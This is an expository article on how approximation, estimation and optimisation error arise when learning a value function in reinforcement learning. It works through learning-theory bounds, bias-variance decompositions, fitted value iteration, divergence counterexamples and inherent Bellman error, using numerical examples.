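# Approximation error and estimation error in learning a value function

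## What a value function is and the two ways of getting it wrong

A value function takes a situation and returns a prediction of how much reward will follow. Value functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. For example, a chess program that scores a position by the chance of winning from there uses a value function. In most problems of realistic size, nobody can write down the true value function, so the agent has to learn an approximation from experience.

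The learned function can be wrong for two reasons. Before training starts, the programmer chooses a family of functions for the learner to search, such as all linear functions of twenty measurements, or all settings of the weights in a particular neural network. Approximation error occurs when no function in the family is close to the true value function. Estimation error occurs when the family contains a good function but there is too little data to identify it. A larger family lowers approximation error but usually raises estimation error, while more data lowers only estimation error.

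### States, returns and values

At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment produces a numerical reward r_t and a next state s_{t+1}. The usual assumption is that the probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

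The agent's aim is a large total of reward over time, and the return makes this precise:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

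Chance usually enters through the environment, the policy or both, so two runs from the same state can produce different returns. The value of a state is their average over all the runs that the policy could produce from it:

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that has Q can choose between actions by comparing their values, without a model of where each action leads. Both V and Q depend on the policy.

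Since G_t equals r_t + γ G_{t+1}, taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s]

The right-hand side defines an operation on functions, called the Bellman operator T. It maps any guess f to (Tf)(s) = E[r_t + γ f(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s], the expected value of the reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. For γ below 1, V is the only function that T leaves unchanged. A second version of T, used for the values of the best possible policy, works on Q and replaces f(s_{t+1}) with the largest Q(s_{t+1}, a′) over the next actions a′.

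With known probabilities and a modest number of states, the Bellman equation for a given policy is a system of linear equations, one per state, that a computer can solve. A learner normally has only recorded experience, from which it can build two kinds of training target. The first is the observed return G_t, which is correct on average but noisy, because it adds up every chance event until the end of the run. The second is r_t + γ f(s_{t+1}), where f is the learner's current estimate of the value function. Training on the second kind of target is called bootstrapping. A bootstrapped target is available after one step and includes only that step's chance events, but it also includes any errors in f. The rest of this section uses observed returns as targets, so learning V is an ordinary regression problem with states as inputs and returns as labels.

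### The best function in the class

Statistical learning theory provides the terms for describing such problems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the standard framework, which assumes that examples come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. Reinforcement learning can violate both assumptions, because successive states in a run depend on each other and the mix of states shifts whenever the policy changes. Both assumptions hold if the policy stays the same and each run contributes one independently sampled state and the return that followed it.

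The hypothesis class F is the set of functions that the learner may choose from. A loss measures the error on one example, and the usual choice for values is the squared error (G − f(s))². The risk R(f) is the expected loss over the whole distribution. The learner cannot compute it, because the distribution is unknown. It can compute the empirical risk R_n(f), the average loss on its n examples. Two members of F matter for what follows:

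- f_F, the best-in-class function, has the lowest risk in F.
- f_n, the empirical risk minimiser, has the lowest empirical risk in F, and so depends on which examples happened to turn up.

Among all functions whatever, inside F or outside it, the one with the lowest squared risk is V itself. This follows from an identity that Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, use for regression in general. Applied to returns, it reads:

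R(f) = E[(V(s) − f(s))²] + E[(G − V(s))²]

This follows from writing G − f(s) as (G − V(s)) + (V(s) − f(s)) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because, within any one state, the returns average to V(s) and V(s) − f(s) is constant. This leaves the squared distance from f to V plus the variance of the returns around their mean, which is the noise. The noise does not depend on f, so even a perfect value function has a risk equal to the noise. A high training loss on observed returns is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the value estimates are poor.

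### Deriving the split

The quantity of interest is the excess risk, R(f_n) − R(V), from which the noise has already dropped out. Subtract and add the risk of the best-in-class function:

R(f_n) − R(V) = [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(V)]

The bracket containing f_n is the estimation error, and the other is the approximation error. Neither can be negative, since f_F has the lowest risk in F and V has the lowest risk of all. The split is useful because the approximation error depends only on the true value function, the class and the distribution of states, while the estimation error is random and varies with the sample. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, point out that this split holds for any loss, unlike the better-known split into bias and variance, which people often confuse with it.

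Why should a larger class make estimation harder? A short argument in lecture slides by Girosi, in *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory*, gives the reason. Suppose that for every function in F the empirical risk lies within some margin Ω of the true risk. Then

R(f_n) ≤ R_n(f_n) + Ω ≤ R_n(f_F) + Ω ≤ R(f_F) + 2Ω

The middle step holds because f_n has the lowest empirical risk in the class. The estimation error is therefore at most 2Ω. The hard requirement is that the margin Ω must hold for every function in the class. For a single function picked in advance, the ordinary law of large numbers brings the empirical risk close to the true risk. But the learner picks f_n after seeing the data, because its empirical risk is low, and in a rich class some functions will fit well by luck. The margin that covers the whole class shrinks with more examples and grows with more functions.

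### An example with two doors

A robot stands in front of a closed door. Behind half of the doors is a charging station, and the value of standing there is 10. Behind the other half is an empty room, and the value is 0. The doors look identical, and the robot's value function takes only the camera image as input, so every function in the class must give both situations the same number c. The approximation error comes from minimising

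½(c − 0)² + ½(c − 10)² = (c − 5)² + 25

The best choice is c = 5, which is wrong by 5 at every door, for a squared error of 25. A million more runs would only confirm more precisely that the best c is 5.

Now suppose that each run from a single state, a door with a charging station behind it, returns either 4 or 16 with equal chance. The state's value is 10, and the variance of the returns is 36. Four runs might return 16, 16, 4 and 16, which average 13, an error of 3. An error of this size is typical, because the expected squared error of an average of four runs is 36/4 = 9. With 400 runs, it falls to 0.09. The class contains the value 10, so collecting more runs is enough to bring the estimate close to it.

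Both errors are present when the robot learns c from a mixed sample. Suppose runs at the empty rooms return −6 or 6 with equal chance, so that the noise is 36 everywhere, and the robot collects two returns from each kind of door. The expected risk of the fitted c is then 70, made up of 36 of noise, 25 of approximation error and 9 of estimation error. If the robot can read a label on the door and the class allows a separate number for each kind, the approximation error disappears, but the estimation error doubles to 18 because each number is estimated from two returns instead of four. With 400 returns, half from each kind of door, the excess risk is 25.09 for the small class and 0.18 for the larger one.

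The example also shows that the line between approximation error and noise depends on what counts as the state. If the state is only the camera image, then the value of "closed door" is 5, the small class has zero approximation error, and the noise is 61 instead of 36, so the total is unchanged. Treating the 25 as approximation error makes sense when somebody could supply the missing information, for instance by adding a sensor or a memory.

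*On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation, in which the agent sees only part of the state and has to act on some summary of its history. The risk above measures prediction error, while this paper measures the return the agent loses by acting on what it has learned, but both split in the same way. One part of the loss, the asymptotic bias, remains even with unlimited data, and the other, which the paper calls overfitting, comes from the finite sample. A coarser summary makes overfitting less likely because it leaves fewer policies to choose among. With two actions, ten distinct summaries allow 1,024 deterministic policies, and twenty allow about a million.

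A coarse summary introduces bias, which François-Lavet and colleagues bound by 2εR_max/(1 − γ)³. R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε measures how far the probabilities of the hidden states given the summary differ from those given the full history. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.9 it is 2,000 εR_max, but no policy can collect more than 10 R_max, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005. If the robot's history reveals which door it is facing and the summary discards this, ε is 1. The theorem does establish that the bias vanishes as the summary approaches the full information.

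### Optimisation error

So far the learner has found the exact minimum of the empirical risk. In practice training proceeds by small adjustments and stops at some point, with a function f_out that has not quite reached it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third term for this in 2007:

R(f_out) − R(V) = [R(f_out) − R(f_n)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(V)]

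The new bracketed term is the optimisation error. They tolerate some of it because the empirical risk only approximates the true risk, so minimising it to many decimal places gains little. When computing time is scarce, a learner may do better by stopping early on each problem and using the time saved to process more examples. When examples are scarce and time is plentiful, training can continue until the optimisation error is negligible, leaving only the two original terms.

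The table gives the typical effect of each change, following Bottou and Bousquet, with a column for noise added.

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | same | falls | depends on the algorithm | same |
| Larger class | falls | rises | depends on the algorithm | same |
| Longer training | same | same | falls | same |

These are tendencies, and large neural networks do not always follow the middle row. The optimisation error can also be negative. Suppose the robot's four returns average 8, and training starts from c = 0 and stops at 6. Full training would have reached 8, whose squared distance from the best value of 5 is 9. Stopping at 6 reduces the squared distance to 1, so the optimisation error on this sample is 1 − 9 = −8.

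### Where the idea comes from

*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) traces the split to a three-page paper from 1968, in which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced a uniform law of large numbers. This kind of result supplies the margin Ω for a whole class at once. Their 1974 book and Vapnik's 1982 book use the law to divide any argument that a machine will learn into three parts: how well the model can approximate, how well the data determine the choice, and what the algorithm can compute.

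Girosi's slides instead credit the statistician Andrew Barron with first stating the two-part division clearly. The attributions can be reconciled. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron (1994) observed that learning theory for neural networks had concentrated on estimation error, and then bounded both errors together for networks with one hidden layer. In that bound, adding nodes to the network lowers the approximation term and raises the estimation term. Barron studied regression on independent examples, which is also the setting for fitting a value function to observed returns under a fixed policy.

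## How class size and sample size trade when the targets are observed returns

Learning a value function from observed returns is ordinary regression, so regression bounds apply to it directly. These bounds quantify how much estimation error a larger class can add. In each bound, n is the number of independent examples, where each example is one state and its return, taken from a separate run.

### Many candidates, one sample

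The more functions a class contains, the more of them fit the sample well by luck. If each poor function has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting well, a learner that searches 5,000 of them can expect about five to do so.

Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, turns this observation into a bound for a class with a finite number of functions, |F|. Suppose the loss on any example lies between 0 and B. For one function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n independent examples can stray from its expectation:

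P(|R_n(f) − R(f)| ≥ Ω) ≤ 2 exp(−2nΩ²/B²)

The probability that at least one of the |F| functions strays this far is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is |F| times the right-hand side. Setting that sum equal to a small number δ and solving for Ω gives a margin that holds for the whole class at once. The estimation error is at most twice the margin, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

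R(f_n) − R(f_F) ≤ B √(2 log(2|F|/δ) / n)

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.046 for a thousand functions and 0.059 for a million. About 65% more data would offset this thousandfold increase in class size.

Linear functions and neural networks have continuous weights, so their classes are infinite and this bound does not apply directly. The usual remedy is to pick a finite set of representatives such that every function in F lies within a distance ε of one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. In a class with d adjustable weights, halving ε doubles the number of grid points along each of d axes, so the covering number grows roughly as (1/ε)^d and its logarithm as d log(1/ε). This is why the number of parameters is often used to measure capacity. With a suitable ε, the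 bound on the estimation error is of order √((d/n) log(n/d)).

The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of capacity, though. Rademacher complexity instead measures how closely, on average, the best-matching function in the class can follow random signs put in place of the labels. A class that can follow random signs can also follow noise. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most W, this leads to a bound of 2GRW/√n on the expected estimation error, where R is the typical length of the feature vector and G limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a linear value function with a million features can have a low capacity if its weights have to stay small.

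### The exact cost of a linear class

Each function in a linear class is a weighted sum of d features, which are numbers computed from the state. For least-squares fitting, the estimation error has an exact formula. Bach proves it under three assumptions: the sampled states are fixed, V belongs to the class, and the noise in the returns is independent with the same variance σ² at every state. The expected estimation error, averaged over the sampled states, is then

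σ²d/n

The proof is geometric and treats the n returns as one vector with n coordinates. The predictions that the class can produce at the n states form a d-dimensional subspace, and least squares finds the point in it closest to the returns, which is their perpendicular projection. The true values already lie in the subspace, so the projection does not change them. The noise vector has an expected squared length of nσ², spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, and the projection keeps d of these directions. The projected noise therefore has an expected squared length of dσ², or σ²d/n per state.

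If V lies outside the class, the best function in the class is the projection of the true values onto it. The estimation error is still σ²d/n, and the approximation error is added to it. If the noise varies from state to state but its variance never exceeds σ², then σ²d/n is an upper bound on the estimation error.

With a noise variance σ² of 25, d = 20 features and n = 1,000 returns, the estimation error σ²d/n is 0.5. Because the model fits some of the noise, the training error averages σ²(1 − d/n), or 24.5, while the error on fresh returns from the same states averages σ²(1 + d/n), or 25.5. The training error therefore understates the error on new returns by 2σ²d/n on average, which is 1 here.

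Bach also gives a matching lower bound. With Gaussian noise, no method of turning returns into weights can guarantee an expected error below σ²d/n for every value function in the class. Adding features therefore raises the lowest error that can be guaranteed, unless the programmer knows something more about V, such as that its weights are small. The expected error is higher when the states are random too. For features with a Gaussian distribution it is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is 0.51 instead of 0.5 at 1,000 returns, but 56 instead of 17 at 30 returns.

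### A worked example

Suppose the state is a position s along a corridor of length 1, and the true value is V(s) = 10s. The returns have a standard deviation of 5 around V(s), so the noise variance is 25. The class divides the corridor into m equal bins and assigns one number to each. The learner collects n returns, n/m from each bin, and averages the returns within each bin.

Within one bin, the true value rises by 10/m. The best constant is the value at the bin's midpoint. Over an interval of length L, the average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12, so the approximation error is

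(10/m)²/12 = 100/(12m²)

The average of n/m returns has a variance of 25 divided by n/m, so the estimation error is

25m/n

This is the linear formula again, since the bins amount to m features, each equal to 1 inside its own bin and 0 elsewhere. (If the states fall at random within each bin, the slope of V adds a little to the variance. At m = 10 and n = 1,500 it adds less than 0.001.)

| Returns (n) | Bins (m) | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
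|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2 | 2.0833 | 0.0333 | 2.1167 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.2500 |
| 1,500 | 20 | 0.0208 | 0.3333 | 0.3542 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 0.0008 | 1.6667 | 1.6675 |
| 12,000 | 2 | 2.0833 | 0.0042 | 2.0875 |
| 12,000 | 10 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.1042 |
| 12,000 | 20 | 0.0208 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| 12,000 | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.2083 | 0.2092 |

With 1,500 returns, ten bins give the lowest total error. Two bins are too coarse to capture the slope, and a hundred bins leave only 15 returns to average in each. With 12,000 returns, the best number of bins rises to 20. The extra 10,500 returns would barely reduce the error with two bins, since nearly all of the error at m = 2 is approximation error.

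To find the best m in general, set the derivative of the total with respect to m to zero:

−100/(6m³) + 25/n = 0, so m³ = 2n/3

At the optimal m, one more bin would add as much to the estimation error as it removes from the approximation error. Because the approximation error falls in proportion to 1/m² and the estimation error rises in proportion to m, the estimation error at that point is exactly twice the approximation error.

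Substituting the best m into the total gives 25/m², or

25 (3/(2n))^(2/3)

The error therefore shrinks as n^(−2/3). With eight times as much data, the best number of bins doubles and the error falls to a quarter of its value. In the table, for example, it falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. In a class of fixed size, the estimation error shrinks faster, as 1/n, but the total error cannot fall below the approximation error, which is 0.083 for ten bins.

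The best number of bins also depends on how noisy the returns are, and returns are often much noisier than the labels in other regression problems. If the standard deviation of the returns doubles to 10, the best number of bins for 1,500 returns drops from ten to six and the total error rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

A programmer who knew that V was a straight line could do far better with a linear class. That class has two weights, an intercept and a slope, and contains V, so its estimation error with 1,500 returns is about 2 × 25/1,500 = 0.033. Bins have a slower rate because they assume less about V. Nowak (2009), in *Estimation of Lipschitz smooth functions*, sets up the general problem, in which the learner knows only that the true function on [0, 1] changes by at most L|t − s| between any two points t and s. In lecture notes on the same problem, *Nonparametric Regression and Density Estimation*,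 Kandasamy, Xiong and Zhao (2023) prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error that both shrink as n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Under this assumption, no other method has a substantially better rate than bins with constant values.

### More inputs, and Barron's bound for neural networks

The corridor has a single input variable. With q variables and b bins along each, the class has b^q numbers to estimate. The approximation error still falls as 1/b², but the estimation error now rises as b^q/n, and the lowest total error shrinks only as n^(−2/(2+q)). With ten variables the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

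A smoother V is easier to approximate. Girosi works out the case of trigonometric polynomials, which are sums of sines and cosines. If V is a function of q variables with s square-integrable derivatives, a sum with k coefficients can approximate it with a squared error of order k^(−2s/q). A function of ten variables thus needs five derivatives for this error to fall as fast as 1/k.

*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) shows that a neural network with one hidden layer of k nodes can approximate a suitable function V with squared error at most of order C²/k. Each node passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. The 1/k rate holds in any number of dimensions. The constant C measures how much rapid variation V contains, and is computed by splitting V into waves with a Fourier transform, multiplying each wave's magnitude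 by its frequency, and adding up the results.

The network's advantage comes from the weights inside its nodes. Bins and sine waves are fixed before training, which only sets how much of each to use. In a network, training also sets the direction, position and steepness of each S-curve, so it can put the nodes where V changes most.

These inner weights have to come from the data as well, and in 1994 Barron added the cost of estimating them. A network with k nodes and q inputs has k(q + 2) + 1 weights. A covering argument over these weights shows that the total error is at most of order

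C²/k + (kq/n) log n

The first term is the approximation error and the second the estimation error. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best width and the resulting error:

k ≈ C √(n/(q log n)), with a total of order C √(q log n / n)

If we leave out the unknown constant factors and set C = 10, q = 8 and n = 100,000, the best width is about 330 nodes and the total is about 0.61. With 400,000 examples, the width rises to about 620 and the total falls to 0.32. Only the proportions are meaningful, because the constant factors could change the widths and totals a great deal. The total falls at a rate of about n^(−1/2), which is slower than the n^(−2/3) rate for the corridor but, unlike the rate for bins, does not get worse as inputs are added.

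The error bound can still depend on the number of inputs, q, through C. Barron notes that C grows exponentially with q for many functions that depend only on the distance from a point, and for many products of one-variable functions, but only in proportion to q for some other families. Girosi similarly notes that requiring C to be finite excludes more functions as the dimension rises. For a value function, nobody knows C in advance. If V jumps, say at the edge of a cliff where one more step ends the run, C is infinite and the theorem does not apply, even though a single steep node might fit the jump well. The theorem also ignores optimisation error, because it assumes that the learner finds the global minimum of its training criterion.

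The formula for the estimation term is exact for linear classes and has a matching lower bound. For networks, Barron proved only an upper bound, and Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that an upper bound that grows with width does not show that wide networks have a high estimation error. Showing that would require a lower bound for the cases that arise in practice. Measured test error can fall again once a network is large enough to fit all of its training data, a pattern known as double descent. Barron's width is therefore sufficient for a guarantee, but a larger network may do just as well.

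### How the split relates to bias and variance

Barron's 1994 paper puts "bias" in brackets after approximation error and "variance" after estimation error, and many textbooks and articles do the same. Brown and Ali collected more than a dozen examples and then worked out how the two pairs of terms are actually related.

Bias and variance describe how the trained function behaves across many repetitions of the whole training procedure, each with a fresh sample of the same size. Let f_out be the function that one repetition produces, and let f̄ be the average of these functions at each state. For squared error, the bias (strictly, the squared bias) is the expected squared distance from f̄ to the true value function V, E[(V(s) − f̄(s))²]. The variance is the expected squared distance from f_out to f̄, E[(f_out(s) − f̄(s))²]. Neither definition uses the best-in-class function f_F.

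Brown and Ali's theorem brings it in:

bias = [R(f_F) − R(V)] + [R(f̄) − R(f_F)]

variance = E[R(f_out) − R(f_n)] + E[R(f_n) − R(f̄)]

The bias is the approximation error plus a term called the estimation bias. The variance is the expected optimisation error plus the estimation variance. Adding the estimation bias to the estimation variance cancels R(f̄) and leaves the expected estimation error, E[R(f_n)] − R(f_F). The estimation error therefore contributes to both the bias and the variance.

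For squared error, the proof derives the bias first and then the variance. The risk of any function is its squared distance from V plus the noise, so the bias equals R(f̄) − R(V), and adding and subtracting R(f_F) gives its formula. The trained functions average to f̄ at every state, so the cross term vanishes when we expand their squared distance from the returns around f̄. The variance is therefore E[R(f_out)] − R(f̄), and adding and subtracting E[R(f_n)] gives its formula. Brown and Ali prove the theorem for a wider family of losses, the Bregman divergences, with a different kind of average replacing the ordinary mean.

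The two splits coincide for ordinary least squares with a linear class. The fitted weights average to the best-in-class weights, so f̄ equals f_F and the estimation bias is zero. The computer solves for the minimum exactly, so the optimisation error is also zero. Bias therefore equals approximation error, and variance equals estimation error. The corridor with fixed bins is an example. With ten bins and 1,500 returns, the bias is 0.083 and the variance is 0.167. The splits differ once the learner adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, because the average fit then moves away from f_F and the estimation bias becomes positive.

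In other classes the estimation bias can be negative, because the average of several functions from a class need not belong to the class. Return to the corridor with V(s) = 10s, but let the class contain every function with a single step, placed anywhere. The best of these steps from 2.5 to 7.5 at the midpoint, with an approximation error of 2.08. Now suppose that training produces one of two functions with equal chance, each of them the empirical risk minimiser on its own sample:

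- a step from 2 to 7 at s = 0.4
- a step from 3 to 8 at s = 0.6

The average of the trained functions is 2.5 up to 0.4, 5 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 7.5 above 0.6. It has two steps and is closer to V than any single-step function, with a squared error of 1.33. This error is the bias, and it equals the approximation error of 2.08 plus an estimation bias of −0.75. The variance is 1.00. Each trained function has an excess risk of 2.33, which equals the bias plus the variance, and also the approximation error plus an estimation error of 0.25.

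Brown and Ali found the same effect in an experiment with regression trees, which split the input range repeatedly and predict a constant in each piece. The true function was x + 5 sin(2x) for x between 0 and 15, with noise of standard deviation 3. They trained trees of increasing depth on 1,000 data sets of 100 points each. Beyond a depth of six, the bias was zero because a negative estimation bias cancelled the nonzero approximation error they measured.

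Their measurement probably overstates how inadequate the trees are, because they defined the class as the 1,000 trees that training had produced and took the best of these as f_F. A tree of depth seven can have 128 pieces, and 128 equal pieces would fit this function with a squared error of only about 0.06, against a noise variance of 9. The full class of deep trees is therefore nearly adequate, although none of the trained trees fit the function that closely. The logical point does not depend on this experiment, because the corridor example establishes it with a class that really is too small.

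If an experimenter trains the same network on many samples and the average prediction is right at every state, the bias is zero. This does not show that any single setting of the weights would be right at every state. That hardly matters if the agent keeps all the trained networks and uses their average prediction as its value function. If it keeps only one, the variance remains. The estimation error cannot be negative, so wherever the estimation bias is negative, the estimation variance must be at least as large as the size of that bias.

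## What changes when the targets contain the learner's own estimates

Regression on observed returns estimates the values of the policy that collected the data. A weak chess player's results, for example, reveal little about what a position is worth to a strong player. To learn the best policy, an agent would ideally train on states labeled with returns earned under optimal control. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) points out that nobody can collect such data before knowing how to control the system.

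Bootstrapped targets avoid this problem because they need only the learner's current estimate, but any approximation error in that estimate enters the next round of targets, where it can grow.

### Fitted value iteration

The optimal value function V* gives the highest value that any policy can achieve from each state. The version of the Bellman operator for the best policy, written here for state values, is

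(Tf)(s) = max over a of E[r + γ f(s′) | s, a]

Each exact application of T shrinks the largest error in f by at least a factor of γ, so repeating it leads to V* from any starting point. With a large state space, a computer can neither apply T at every state nor store the result. Fitted value iteration replaces both steps with approximations. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, analyse a version that uses a simulator:

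1. Draw N states from a chosen distribution μ.
2. For each of these states and each action, simulate M rewards and next states.
3. For each action, average r + γV_k(s′) over the M draws. The largest of these averages is the target for that state.
4. Let V_{k+1} be the function in F that best fits the N targets.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop after K rounds.

The agent then acts greedily, choosing in each state the action with the highest expected r + γV_K(s′).

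Step 4 is a regression, with an approximation error (the distance from TV_k to the nearest function in F) and an estimation error (from finite N and M). But the target function, TV_k, changes every round and depends on the learner's previous estimate.

Step 3 also introduces a bias that ordinary regression does not have, because the largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. Suppose a state has two actions, each yielding +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both are worth 0. With M = 1, at least one action yields +1 three times in four, so the expected target is 0.5. With M = 100, the expected target is about 0.06.

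### A class that contains the answer can still fail

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave a counterexample in which fitted value iteration diverges even though F contains the true value function. Its simplest form has two states and one action, and both states always lead to state 2. All rewards are zero, so the true value of each state is zero. Each function in F has a single weight w and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2, so w = 0 gives the true value function.

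Start with w = 1 and γ = 0.9. The next state is always state 2, whose current estimate is 2, so both targets are 1.8. The least-squares fit is

w = (1 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.8)/(1² + 2²) = 1.08

Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, so after 30 rounds it is about 10. In general the multiplier is 6γ/5, so w diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/6. This happens even though there is no sampling noise and the distance from F to the true value function is zero.

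The trouble arises because no single value of w matches both targets. Matching the target at state 1 would take w = 1.8, and matching it at state 2 would take w = 0.9. The fitted value, w = 1.08, is a compromise that raises the estimate for state 2 from 2 to 2.16, and both of the next targets depend on that estimate.

If the data came from running the system, w would shrink to zero instead. After its first step the agent is always in state 2, so nearly all the data would come from there, and fitting state 2 alone multiplies w by 0.9 each round. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which nudges the weights towards a bootstrapped target after each step. With a linear class, TD learning converges if it samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, but it can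 diverge with other sampling frequencies.

Leemon Baird published another counterexample with zero rewards in 1995. Its linear class has more weights than there are states and can represent every value function, so exact least-squares fitting would reproduce every target and converge. But the weights diverge when the learner takes small gradient steps and updates all states equally often. The divergence therefore comes from the combination of update rule and sampling.

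Some fitting methods, such as the bins in the corridor example, can never diverge in this way. A bin's new value is an average of the targets inside it, so it cannot exceed the largest target, whereas the linear fit above turned two targets of 1.8 into an estimate of 2.16. Geoffrey Gordon named such methods averagers in 1995. With an averager the iteration converges, and Munos and Szepesvári quote a bound of 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the distance from V* to the functions that the averaging leaves unchanged. Averaging over bins leaves every function in the class unchanged, so it is enough that the class contains a good approximation to V*. However, requiring an averager restricts the choice of class and rules out ordinary linear regression and neural networks.

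### Inherent Bellman error

For other classes, the distance from F to V* is the wrong measure of approximation error. Munos and Szepesvári use the inherent Bellman error instead:

ε_B = sup over g in F of [ inf over f in F of ‖f − Tg‖ ]

The inherent Bellman error, ε_B, is the largest distance between the Bellman update Tg of any function g in the class and the function in the class nearest to Tg. The norm that measures this distance averages the pth power of the differences over the sampling distribution μ, where p is usually 2. If ε_B is zero, the class is Bellman complete, meaning it can represent the update of each of its members.

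In the two-state example, the update of (w, 2w) is (1.8w, 1.8w), and the nearest member of the class is (1.08w, 2.16w). With both states weighted equally, the root-mean-square distance between them is 0.57|w|. Since w can be any number, ε_B is infinite. Capping |w| at 10 would reduce ε_B to 5.7 and keep the iteration from diverging, but w would climb to 10 and stay there.

Enlarging a class can never increase its distance from V*, but it can increase ε_B. The added functions may help match the existing updates, but they also produce updates of their own that the class has to match. The table shows both measures for four classes in the two-state example, each containing the one before it.

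| Class | Distance to V* | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Only V* = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| V* and (1, 2) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Every (w, 2w) | 0 | infinite |
| Every function of the two states | 0 | 0 |

The class that contains only V* is complete because TV* = V*. If we add (1, 2), its update is (1.8, 1.8), and the nearest function in the larger class is (1, 2) itself. So with bootstrapped targets, we can no longer assume that a larger class has a lower approximation error.

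A rich enough class does bring ε_B down in smooth environments, where expected rewards and transition probabilities change only gradually between nearby states. Because the update takes an expectation over next states, it turns any bounded function g into a smooth one. Munos and Szepesvári use this to show that ε_B is no larger than the error of approximating arbitrary functions of that smoothness. To do so, they keep the class bounded by cutting off values beyond the largest possible return. The approximation error falls to zero as the class grows for polynomials, wavelets and many other standard families.

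Completeness is a strong assumption, and theorists have tried to do without it. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) summarises the results for learning from a fixed data set. Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that realizability and good coverage of the states are not enough for sample-efficient learning in general. Xie and Jiang had found a partial workaround in 2021, a tournament between candidate functions that needs only realizability. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, still use the inherent Bellman error, but they let the class change between rounds, so the error measures how well each class can represent the updates of functions in the previous one.

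*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) weakens the assumption by leaving out functions that the learner is unlikely to return. It analyses a method that searches for a function close to its own Bellman update, and computes the inherent Bellman error only over functions g with ‖g − Tg‖ ≤ r. In the two-state example, ‖g − Tg‖ is 0.58|w|, so this localised error is at most 0.98r and goes to zero with r, although the ordinary inherent Bellman error is infinite. So although fitted value iteration fails on this example, a method that searches directly for a small Bellman error would find w = 0.

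### The bound and its three kinds of error

A short argument shows how errors build up over the rounds. Suppose that each fit misses its target function TV_k by at most ε at every state. Since T shrinks the largest error by γ, the largest error e_k of V_k satisfies

e_{k+1} ≤ γ e_k + ε

After many rounds, the error is at most ε/(1 − γ). Acting greedily on a value function whose largest error is e loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) in value relative to the optimal policy. The total loss is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from repeated fitting and the other from repeated decisions based on the result.

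Regression controls the average error over sampled states, though, and not the largest error. Munos and Szepesvári extended the argument to average errors and finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the greedy policy after K rounds is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² · C^{1/p} · ε_B + O(γ^K V_max) + O( (D L₁/N)^{1/(2p)} + (L₂/M)^{1/2} )

- The term containing ε_B is the approximation error. C is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly μ covers the states that policies can reach.
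- The term containing γ^K is the error from stopping after K rounds, where V_max is the largest possible value. It plays the part of optimisation error.
- The terms containing N and M are the estimation error. D is the pseudo-dimension of F, a measure of capacity that grows with the number of weights in a linear class. L₁ = log N + log(K/δ) and L₂ = log(N|A|) + log(K/δ), where |A| is the number of actions, both grow slowly.

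The multiplier on the approximation error, 2γ/(1 − γ)², is 7.5 at γ = 0.6, 180 at γ = 0.9, and 19,800 at γ = 0.99. The iteration term also shrinks more slowly when γ is high. Twenty rounds at γ = 0.6 reduce γ^K to 0.00004, while the same reduction at γ = 0.99 takes about 1,000 rounds.

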